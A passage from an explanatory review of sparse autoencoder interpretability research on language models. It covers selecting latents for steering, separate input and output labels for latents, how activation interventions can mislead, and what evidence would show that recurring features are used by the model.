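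Many latents have little effect on the output, which could hide a closer relationship. The researchers therefore amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p_{\text{normal}}), \qquad C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They selected latents with a large change in either direction. This improved steering in all three models:

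| Latents used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

After selection, readability no longer predicted success. In the 2025 version of the paper, its correlation with the percentage improvement from selection was −0.069, with an interval that includes zero. Percentage improvement is an imperfect measure here, because an SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large gain. The version published at ICLR 2026 describes a comparison with the steering score after selection, and its abstract again reports a correlation of about zero.

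These correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the more readable latents *within* a dictionary steer better. Steering is also an imperfect test of use, because it can push a latent far beyond the strengths the model normally produces, and a latent could be important to the model's ordinary computation without being a good way to control its output. But the study undermines the common shortcut of choosing a dictionary by its label scores and assuming that its latents will have the effects their labels suggest.

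### Separate labels for causes and effects

Part of the problem may be that one label has to describe both a feature's input and its output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give each latent an input label for what activates it, an output label for what it promotes, and a functional label for how the two are connected. In their example, a latent fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Calling it a cat feature or a cuteness feature would describe only half of what it does. The functional label describes it as making affectionate words more likely when cats are mentioned.

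A language model agent writes the three labels, tests them and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds. To test an input label, it writes passages that should activate the latent and near misses that should not. For the output label, it amplifies the latent and lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall. The output score is the share of the total rise that the label covers, minus a penalty for including tokens whose scores fall.

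An output label can score lower for being too broad. Suppose amplification raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. The broader label "words describing animals" covers the same 5 points but also includes "fierce", so it scores 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, the input labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. The output labels scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method. Among latents for which both labels were reliable, 70.7% had input and output labels with different meanings. This broadly agrees with the earlier comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

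A language model has to turn what it has read into a prediction of what comes next, so we should expect many latents to detect one thing and promote another. This doesn't make most latents incoherent, but it does mean that an accurate label for a latent's input usually leaves out its effect on the output. For example, the model may well use a latent labelled "cats" for something other than writing about cats. Premise 3 of the readability argument assumes that an accurate input label also describes the effect.

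The functional labels are harder to trust because a language model both proposed and judged the connections, and language models can often find a plausible connection between two topics. A second model agreed with the judge's pass or fail decision in 80.4% of cases, and ratings by two researchers on 40 latents correlated with the judge's scores at 0.81 and 0.78. A useful further control would pair the input label of one latent with the output label of another and measure how often the judge still rates the link as convincing.

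### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

Changing a latent tests its effect more directly than any label does, but it can give false positives or false negatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate a false positive with an example based on a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model's activation has three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The third number causes this difference. The model ignores the first, and the second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs.

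Now suppose a researcher suspects that the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the difference, and copies A's value along this direction into B. The result is

$$(0, 0, 0) + v\,\big(v \cdot (2, 0, 1)\big) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if the researcher were right. But the third number, which normally produces the output, is still 0. The edit has taken a signal from the number that the model doesn't use and written it to one that is normally inactive. Copying each number separately would reveal the mistake, because only the third changes the output when copied.

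Removing a latent can give a false negative when another latent carries the same information. For example, if two latents both encode that a noun is plural, and later layers need only one of them, removing either one alone will change nothing. This is another reason to be cautious about the low rate of changed answers that Usama and Chang found.

The SAE's error can also distort the result. One remedy is to leave the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct in place, and add only the change in the latents:

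$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(z' - z)$$

If *z*′ equals *z*, the activation is unchanged and the model runs normally. The earlier definition of strong faithfulness compares two reconstructions, which also cancels the direct damage, but both runs lack whatever the SAE failed to capture. Neither approach guarantees that the model could produce the edited activation on its own, so the new strengths should come from real text where possible.

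### Evidence that would support each inference

The most useful control still missing from the argument from recurrence is a comparison between latents in two *different* untrained networks. Suppose latents for single tokens match there with a correlation of 0.9, while latents for harmful requests match at 0.1. A correlation of 0.9 between trained models would then be weak evidence that training produced the match for single-token latents, but strong evidence that it did for harmful-request latents. Comparing models trained on texts with little overlap would also help to distinguish features that recur only because the models read the same text from those that recur without it.

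Text unlike the training text can test whether a latent tracks a property or only the words that usually express it. A latent labeled "plural nouns" might fire only on thousands of common plurals from the training text. If it also fires on invented ones, as in "three blickets were", it must depend on something more general. This would strengthen both arguments, because a property that the model has to work out from context is less likely to be a leftover from its input. It would still not show what later layers do with the property.

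Showing that a model uses a feature requires interventions. The same edit should have the same kind of effect in every model that shares the feature, and a larger effect than editing an unmatched latent that fires equally often. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a similar experiment that would match latents across seeds, paraphrases and languages, then test whether closer matches predict more similar effects. If they do, recurrence would be a useful indicator of function, and we could start to estimate the factor in Bayes' rule instead of guessing it.

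Their survey suggests that such evidence is still scarce. They grade evidence that a feature has a role in the model's computation on three levels. It is weak if latents merely fire together, moderate if a targeted intervention has the predicted effect, and stronger if the study also controls for the SAE's error and tests alternative routes through the model. They note that recurrence across dictionaries does not by itself validate a feature's meaning.

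Among the 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues recorded 14 on linguistic distinctions that describe features, 13 that edit activations or build systems, and only one that traces how features depend on each other. In general work on SAE methods, 58 studies describe features, 14 edit activations or build systems, and two trace dependencies. Tracing was more common in research on reasoning and adaptation, with eight studies. A study can count in several categories, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the counts don't measure the strength of the evidence or the state of the whole field.

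The clearest positive case in the review by Lamsiyah and colleagues is work by Marks and colleagues on grammatical agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents, kept the SAE's error as a separate part of each circuit, and tested both the latents and the error with controlled interventions. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this as evidence that the features have a role in the model's computation on the tested tasks. They say the next step is to check whether the circuits hold up on other tasks and other kinds of text.
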